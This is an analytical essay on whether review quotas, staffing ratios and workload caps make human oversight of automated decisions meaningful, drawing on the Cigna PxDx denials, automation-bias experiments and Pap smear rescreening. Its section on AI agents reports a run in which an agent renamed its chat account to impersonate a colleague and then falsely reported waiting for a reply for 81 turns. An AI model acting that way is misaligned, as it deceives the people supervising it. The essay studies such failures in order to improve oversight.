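# Do fixed review quotas and staffing ratios produce meaningful human oversight?

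## What numerical oversight rules demand and how to test them

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and step in when something is wrong. Governments and companies rely on it wherever software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a diagnosis or a dismissal notice. Most oversight rules use general terms, but some set a number: a share of decisions that a person must recheck, two people for each decision, a ratio of supervisors to machines, or a daily limit on each reviewer's workload.

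An organisation can meet such a number without making better decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight "meaningful" when human involvement improves the quality of the decisions rather than being a formality (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

### Cigna's batch denials

In many US states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after a company doctor has reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had drawn up a list, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and sent the mismatches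 to the doctors to sign. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Doctors signed all 300,000 denials in a total of about 100 hours, roughly a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months.

The reason was cost. Under the ordinary procedure, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director then reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna had paid many of the smaller claims, which PxDx now let it refuse at little expense. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van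 Terheyden, a physician, appealed one of these denials after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. He lost his first appeal, but an outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient went without care because of it, since the reviews came after the treatment.

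Within weeks, in May 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents, ProPublica reported, joining several state and federal regulators already asking questions. Patients sued in July. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 31 March by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, was the first substantial ruling. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had shown that the system never handled their insurance claims.

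He let the case proceed for the other three. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used PxDx. The judge held that nobody could reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny requests on grounds of medical necessity. He wrote that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

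The plaintiffs' claims are still allegations, since a court at this stage takes their facts as true. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they signed. Under the timetable both sides proposed in that report, they would argue until 24 December 2026 over whether the suit can go forward as a class action.

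### Laws without numbers, and the pull of numbers

The California statute in the Cigna case covers every denial on medical grounds. It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one doctor may sign, and most oversight laws also lack these requirements.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Under the main exceptions, a person can still ask for a human to step in. The article does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on high-risk AI systems, is more detailed. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) lists some of Article 14's general duties: overseers should know the system's limits, be aware of automation bias (the tendency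 to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it), and be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop the system. These duties include no numerical requirement, but one paragraph of the article requires two people to confirm a face recognition match.

The newest example is California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and when they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the reviewer checks the machine's recommendation against personnel files, work product, evaluations or witness interviews, and drops it if these do not support it. An earlier draft went further and required the reviewer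 to carry out "an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The duties start on 1 July 2027, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce them, and legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages. The law lets the employer decide how long the reviewer must spend and how many dismissals one reviewer may corroborate in a day.

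If a rule applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated, the easiest way to avoid it is to add a person who agrees with the machine. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and argues that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the decisions as solely automated. Crick quotes the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which similarly said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. He also cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, which found that they often assume abilities that, on the evidence, people do not reliably have.

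Numerical rules look like a remedy partly because an inspector can count signatures, names on a rota or entries in a log without being competent to judge the decisions. They also force companies to spend money on reviewers, which is much of their appeal. A general requirement for meaningful review doesn't have that effect. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of each rejection would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Under a hypothetical cap of 100 denials per doctor per day, Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors to sign 300,000 denials in two months (about 40 working days).

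The EDPS itself has moved toward figures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a non-binding self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The checklist includes a defined sample rate for auditing decision logs ("e.g., 10% of the total"), a maximum workload per shift, and more than one independent overseer for decisions with legal effects. It gives no reason for the 10% figure.

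Numerical rules come in four kinds:

- A **review quota** fixes the number or share of decisions that a person must check. The 10% of logs is one. A rule that a person must approve everything is a quota of 100%.
- A **two-person rule** requires two people to check each decision before it takes effect.
- A **staffing ratio** fixes how many people must be on duty per patient, vehicle, user or system.
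- A **workload cap** limits how many items one reviewer may check in a given time.

### What share of the errors gets corrected

For an error to be put right, a reviewer has to see the case, notice that it is wrong, and get the outcome changed before the harm is done. The share of errors corrected is therefore a product:

share of errors corrected = coverage × detection rate × chance that a detection changes the outcome in time

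Coverage is the share of all decisions that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of errors in the reviewed cases that reviewers notice. The formula assumes that reviewers get a random sample, so errors are as common in the cases they review as in the rest. Targeted review instead selects the cases most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong. The first factor then becomes the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed cases, which can be much higher than the share of decisions reviewed.

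If a system makes 100,000 decisions and 1% are wrong, it makes 1,000 errors. Under a quota that requires reviewers to check a random 10% of decisions, they see 10,000 cases, including about 100 errors. If they notice 60% of those errors and the organisation corrects every one they notice, it fixes about 60 of the 1,000 errors, or 6%, and leaves about 940. Each correction takes about 167 reviews.

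A random quota limits how many errors review can catch. At 10% coverage, even flawless reviewers would leave 900 errors in place. A low value for any factor in the product also can't be offset by the others. PxDx had, on paper, full coverage of its denials, but if a doctor who spends about a second on each one notices almost nothing, review catches almost no errors.

The last factor is easy to forget. For a robot or a vehicle, detecting an error even seconds late may be too late. In van Terheyden's case, detection took seven months and an outside reviewer. Patients also have to start appeals themselves, so if Cigna was right that only 5% would appeal, appeals could not have corrected more than 5% of PxDx denials.

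The formula also omits the errors that reviewers add. In the worked example, they see 9,900 correct decisions along with the 100 wrong ones. If they mistakenly override 1% of the correct ones, they create 99 new errors while fixing 60, and the organisation ends up with more wrong decisions than it would have had without review. A rule that rewards overrides can easily have this effect where errors are rare.

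### From headcount to seconds per item

None of the four kinds of rule sets a detection rate. What they do affect is the time a reviewer has, and this is simple to work out:

seconds per item = reviewers × hours of reviewing each × 3,600 ÷ items to review

Suppose the 100,000 decisions are one week's output and the organisation has five reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for actual reviewing. A 10% quota requires them to review 10,000 cases in 150 hours, which leaves 54 seconds per case. If a proper review takes five minutes, the organisation needs about 28 reviewers to meet the quota. Five reviewers can check only 1,800 cases properly, so the organisation can meet the quota with them only by reviewing cases badly.

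The same calculation can check the Cigna story without relying on the disputed 1.2-second figure. An internal scorecard seen by ProPublica lists 121,000 denials by one medical director in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the scorecard, but if the count is right, she could not plausibly have read the patients' files, even if the 1.2-second average is too low.

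*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the constraint generally. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. Once the load exceeds capacity, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention than it needs. Naito presents this as a hypothesis without calibrated values, but cites evidence from patent offices for the link between time and quality. After promotions that cut the hours an examiner has per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, which are on average less valid.

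He also shows how quickly a fixed headcount becomes inadequate. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. A staffing ratio works better because the number of reviewers grows with whatever the ratio is based on, but it protects review time only if it is based on what creates the work. If each user starts generating three times as many decisions, a ratio of one reviewer per thousand users leaves each reviewer with three times as many decisions.

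A workload cap comes closest to guaranteeing time for review, but it only makes the time available. A doctor limited to 100 denials a day has almost five minutes for each one, but she can still click through them in far less time.

Raising the quota may not correct any more errors if the staff stays the same. If the same five reviewers must check 20% of cases instead of 10%, the time for each case falls from 54 seconds to 27. If the detection rate then falls from 60% to 30%, they correct 20% × 30% = 6% of errors, the same share as before. The actual drop in detection has to be measured for each task, since it will differ between reading a scan and checking an invoice.

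### Catching errors and measuring the error rate

Review can also be used to estimate how often the system is wrong. A random sample of 10,000 cases is plenty for that, even though fixing 60 errors out of 1,000 is a poor result if the aim was to catch them. If reviewers missed nothing, the sample would put the error rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Someone who knows that rate can repair the system or switch it off, which helps with all 1,000 errors and with next week's too.

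To catch errors, it makes sense to review the cases where they are likely, but measuring how common they are requires a random sample. Appeals are not a random sample, because people with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal. When the House committee wrote to Cigna, its chair noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the federal programme mainly for older people) appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica reported. Cigna therefore reversed about 16% of all the denials, but little can be inferred from these figures about how many of the other 84% were wrong.

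Measuring also depends on the number of cases in the sample far more than on the share they make up. If a proportion p of decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of decisions wrong, 100 cases give a 63% chance of seeing any error, and 300 cases give 95%.

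An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to interpret a sample with no errors. If n cases contain no error, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce an error-free sample only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which in the example means 1,000 wrong decisions.

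Both results assume a reviewer who notices every error. If reviewers raise no false alarms, or someone weeds them out, a reviewer with detection rate d flags a random case as wrong with probability p × d, so p × d replaces p. The chance of finding at least one error becomes 1 − (1 − p × d)^n, and the limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(n × d). The table applies these formulas to a 10% quota in organisations of different sizes, with 1% of decisions wrong.

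| Decisions made | Cases reviewed (10%) | Chance of finding any error: perfect reviewer | Chance of finding any error: reviewer who notices 60% | Highest likely error rate if none found: perfect reviewer | Highest likely error rate if none found: reviewer who notices 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 18% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 45% | 3% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 95% | 84% | 1% | 1.7% |
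| 10,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A 10% review quota yields 20 cases in an office that makes 200 decisions, which is close to useless, and 100,000 in one that makes a million, which is more than most purposes need. For measurement, a rule would work better if it fixed the number of cases reviewed instead of the percentage.

An unknown detection rate also distorts the trend in reported errors. If the 10,000 cases contain 100 errors and reviewers notice 60% of them, they will report 60, and management will read this as an error rate of 0.6%. If the reviewers then get tired or begin to trust the system and notice only 30%, the reported rate drops to 0.3%. The dashboard shows an improvement even though the system's actual error rate hasn't changed. Naito makes the same point in his notation: an institution sees and responds to V × p × d errors, while V × p × (1 − d) go undetected.

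d has to be measured, for example by placing known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers notice. The EDPS checklist includes a version of this test, called "anomaly injections", and lists the error detection rate as a possible performance indicator. Without such a measurement, a clean sample can mean very little. If reviewers notice one error in a hundred, 300 clean cases are compatible with any error rate up to 100%.

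## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Psychologists have measured detection rates in experiments since the 1940s, and in recent years doctors have measured them using AI advice that contains deliberate mistakes. The rate varies greatly with the conditions of the task, even when the same people look at the same cases.

### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often there was one. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) gives these figures and lists later experiments that found the same pattern with luggage images, driving hazards and skin lesions.

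It also seems to affect professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the 14 radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But one would expect them to be more careful in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and they missed more cancers there.

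People might miss rare targets because they see less, or because they want more evidence before they speak up. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, separates these. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports (the detection rate) and F the share of harmless items that the person wrongly reports. If z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

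sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and someone with a higher criterion is more reluctant to report a target. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 flags 84% of errors and 16% of correct cases. If the criterion rises to 1, the same reviewer flags 50% of errors and 2% of correct cases, with the same sensitivity as before.

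People miss more targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect comes mostly from a change in their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People set a much stricter criterion when targets were rare (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices. The true average shift is probably somewhat smaller, because the smallest studies reported the most extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

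A strict criterion makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. If a share p of cases is wrong, the criterion that minimises total mistakes is ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′. For the reviewer with d′ = 2 and an error rate of 1%, that is 2.3, at which the reviewer would notice only about 10% of the errors. Real reviewers are not nearly that strict, as the radiologists' 70% shows. Still, an employer who scores reviewers on overall accuracy, or complains about every false alarm, pushes them towards a stricter criterion.

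In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one driving task, people missed hazards more often when they were rare, but only if they got this feedback. Reviewers of automated decisions often never learn whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may well overstate the effect for them.

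### What a quota buys as the AI improves

Detection rates can fall sharply when targets are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

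If reviewers of AI decisions behaved like these players and had a quota of 10,000 decisions a month, an error rate of 1% would give them 100 errors, of which they would catch 92 and miss 8. If the developer then cut the error rate to 0.15%, they would catch 4 of 15 errors and miss 11. The AI would make 85% fewer errors, but the reviewed decisions would be no better. Catching one error would take about 2,500 reviews, up from about 109. If reviewers still caught 92% of errors, it would take about 725.

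The drop would probably be smaller in an office, since the players were searching for pictures in a game. But the number of errors reviewers catch under a fixed quota will fall at least as fast as the error rate, and faster if they also detect a smaller share of the errors they see. The players' results also concern how often each particular item appeared, so a reviewer may reliably catch the AI's usual mistakes but keep missing an unusual one, even when mistakes in general are fairly common.

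### Attention over a long session

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

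Regulators have since limited continuous screening in some jobs. Airport baggage screeners, for example, take a break every 20 to 30 minutes. Such limits resemble workload caps, and there is little evidence for them from real workplaces. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies outside the laboratory of whether vigilance declines over time. The first, on wartime radar operators, found a decline, but later studies of 16 radar operators and of baggage screeners did not. In the fourth, radiologists reading mammograms in Norway found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

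Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case. This is strong evidence against a fixed half-hour limit in breast screening, where the researchers recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the expert chooses. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who can't stop when tired, because these experts chose when to take breaks.

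Human review also worked well in the English data. About 1% of the women had cancer. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and screening found 8,761 of the 10,807 cancers that came to light within three years, or 81%. Review can therefore work even when targets are rare, if trained people are looking for something they know well. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55 over a long session, and the faster pace did no harm. Reviewers need enough time to do the job, which the PxDx doctors did not have, but more time than that may not help them find more errors.

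### Wrong advice from a machine

The English experts formed their own view of each image, but someone who checks an AI usually starts from its answer, which creates a risk of automation bias. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, reports what has become the most widely cited test of it in radiology.

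In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. Its last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

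| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right across the 40 cases | AI error rate above which their review helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 28% |

The third column is the detection rate. Inexperienced readers corrected one wrong suggestion in five, and very experienced readers corrected fewer than half.

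The AI's suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The first two groups therefore did worse than the AI, and the most experienced readers did barely better. Readers lost accuracy when they replaced correct suggestions with wrong ones. Review improves the result only when p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f, where p is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate and f is the share of correct suggestions that reviewers spoil. The break-even error rate is f ÷ (d + f). For the very experienced readers that is 0.177 ÷ (0.455 + 0.177), or 28%. An AI with a lower error rate would have chosen more correct categories without them. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but in cancer screening a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

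Every reader saw a suggestion for every image, so the study compares good advice with bad advice but can't show how the same people would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. The 30% error rate was also very high, so real detection rates could be better or worse than these. Readers would probably be more suspicious of a system that often makes errors than of one that is nearly always right.

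Later trials found smaller effects in the same direction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with ChatGPT recommendations that they were free to ignore. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got sound recommendations and averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%.

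Radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sound and in 67.3% when it was wrong, according to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). Residents early in their training accounted for most of the drop, while advanced residents performed about the same in both conditions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. They had rated those recommendations as less trustworthy than the correct ones, so some of them apparently accepted advice they doubted.

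The same work contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice and generally relied on their own judgement. This may be because they were specialists looking at the kind of image they see every day. Together with the results for experienced radiologists and advanced residents, this suggests that the quality of oversight depends heavily on who does the checking. If a rule requires only that "a person" review each case, an employer can meet the quota with the people least able to challenge the automated advice.

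### Officials who may override an algorithm

Government decisions are harder to study this way because there is often no test, like a biopsy in medicine, to show who was right. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that officials can do the checking these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying a human will supervise it, then blame that human when it fails. He proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

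The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. That is worrying, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because officers would also agree with a good tool most of the time. To tell whether officers noticed the tool's mistakes, someone has to know which ratings were wrong as well as how often officers agreed.

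Officials may also notice an error and let it stand. The EDPS points out that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Others have no power to override it. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

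### Long tasks and AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's chat software. Their human supervisors have to judge a chain of actions, in which a mistake may come long before the visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap between that mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. A supervisor who checks only the last few steps will therefore usually miss the original mistake.

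In one run in a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor approving each step could have stopped the renaming, but only if they remembered that the task didn't call for it.

Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They did not test human supervisors, but an attentive person reading the full record could often have found that evidence. In the other 28% of failed runs, a reviewer would have needed outside knowledge or a check of the real system to catch the mistake.

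Reading everything is demanding, however. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The study did not measure how many wrong grades participants found with each approach.

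An agent that asks for permission before every action puts its user in much the same position, with a review quota of 100% and requests that are nearly always harmless. The low-prevalence effect should be strongest there. As with the Durham police, a high approval rate can't confirm this, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was harmless.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

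Warnings do little to stop people from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes experiments with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan either, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how they would have done without the course.

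The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) concludes that explaining a system's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. An explanation might therefore help if it makes an answer quicker to check, for example by pointing to a lab result, and do nothing if it only makes the answer sound better.

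Many designers recommend that reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted each case first on their own, then with the model's answer, and then with its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect. Answering first therefore did not fully protect them. But all the physicians worked in this order, so the study can't show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen the model's answer first, and its estimates are very imprecise. The argument for judging first rests less on these results than on the reasoning that a reviewer who has written down an answer has worked through the case at least once.

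Giving people more time has also had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not work. One possible reason is that extra time doesn't help people whose attention has drifted. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention.

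Only one of the seven attempts worked. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports fewer misses with a related method, in which experimenters mix in known test targets and tell people how they did.

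Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation instead. They had untrained volunteers look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, the researchers falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. Telling volunteers that they were doing better than average made no difference. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, volunteers raised more false alarms without finding more cancers.

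Holding people to account has sometimes helped them miss fewer targets. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers find letters but not cancers, while stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers. In an earlier experiment cited by Kunar and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets when they earned money for correct answers and lost it for misses. An employer couldn't rely on lying to its reviewers for long, however, and these were small laboratory studies. Kunar's had 20 people per group.

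The bursts and the false feedback both made people more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. For the reviewer with d′ = 2, moving the criterion from 1 to 0 raises the detection rate from 50% to 84%. Among 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, the reviewer would catch 34 more errors but also flag about 1,350 more correct decisions, or about 40 false alarms for each extra error caught. This may be worthwhile if a flag sends the case to a second person for a closer look. If the reviewer's override takes effect immediately, the change introduces about 1,350 new errors while correcting 34 more.

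## Rechecking a tenth of negative Pap smears

For more than thirty years, US law has set both a review quota and a workload cap for reading Pap smears. Laboratories have also measured what several kinds of rechecking achieve, so what each one catches can be compared with the time it takes.

For a Pap smear, a clinician takes cells from a woman's cervix and sends them to a laboratory. A trained worker called a cytotechnologist looks for signs of cancer or changes that can lead to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* describes the job as staring at "hundreds of thousands of cells per slide to find a handful" that might matter. Abnormal slides go to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the diagnosis. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing, the laboratory can usually report the slide as negative without anyone else looking at it.

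The Pap test has worked well despite its misses, partly because women take it repeatedly. By the late 1990s, the US death rate from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70% since the test's introduction, according to the CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. If a laboratory misses a quarter of abnormal slides and its misses are independent, three yearly tests will all miss the same lesion 1.6% of the time.

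### "Pap mills" and the 1988 law

In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories at that time paid cytotechnologists by the case or gave them quotas of over 200 slides a day. California sought more than $3 million in damages from one laboratory over alleged deficiencies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. A spokesman for the California Medical Association told the same newspaper, in *Pap Smears*, that supporters of a state bill had shown no "major evidence" of a general problem. Congress nevertheless passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988.

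Under the CLIA rules, a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must rescreen at least 10% of the slides that a laboratory's cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory picks these slides at random from its whole caseload but must include some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. The first reader should not know which slides will be chosen. Software typically marks every tenth negative slide across the laboratory (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008, *Informatics applied to cytology*). The second reading must take place before the laboratory reports the result, so the laboratory can correct any error it finds before reporting.

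The workload cap is 100 slides per person in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which works out at 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes each. Rescreened slides count towards the second reader's own cap, so a laboratory can't meet its quota by giving the extra work to people already at their limit. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader and reassess it every six months, based partly on the 10% review.

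Federal inspectors also check laboratories through special surveys, in which outside experts reread at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly slides and never fewer than 100. Between 1992 and 1994, regulators closed ten laboratories, fewer than 1% of the total, as threats to public health.

### What the 10% catches

Most rescreened slides really are negative. The largest set of results comes from an independent laboratory that rescreened a random sample of at least a million negative smears over 15 years. It changed 0.3% to 0.7% of them from negative to abnormal, according to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*. The abnormal results include borderline slides, on which the cells look odd but may be harmless.

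Second readers also miss many abnormal slides. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, an automated screening system. Human rescreeners missed 73% of the abnormal slides they rescreened, more than three times the first readers' miss rate. They missed every slide with a definite lesion (low-grade or worse), though there were few of these. Rescreening with AutoPap missed 34% of abnormal slides and found 80, while routine human rescreening found 11.

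If rescreeners detect 27% of the abnormal slides they recheck, rescreening a tenth of negative slides catches only 10% × 27% = 2.7% of the abnormal slides that the first readers missed. The trial's results fit this fairly well. Its published rates imply that the first readers missed roughly 300 abnormal slides, and human rescreeners found 11 of them, or about 4%.

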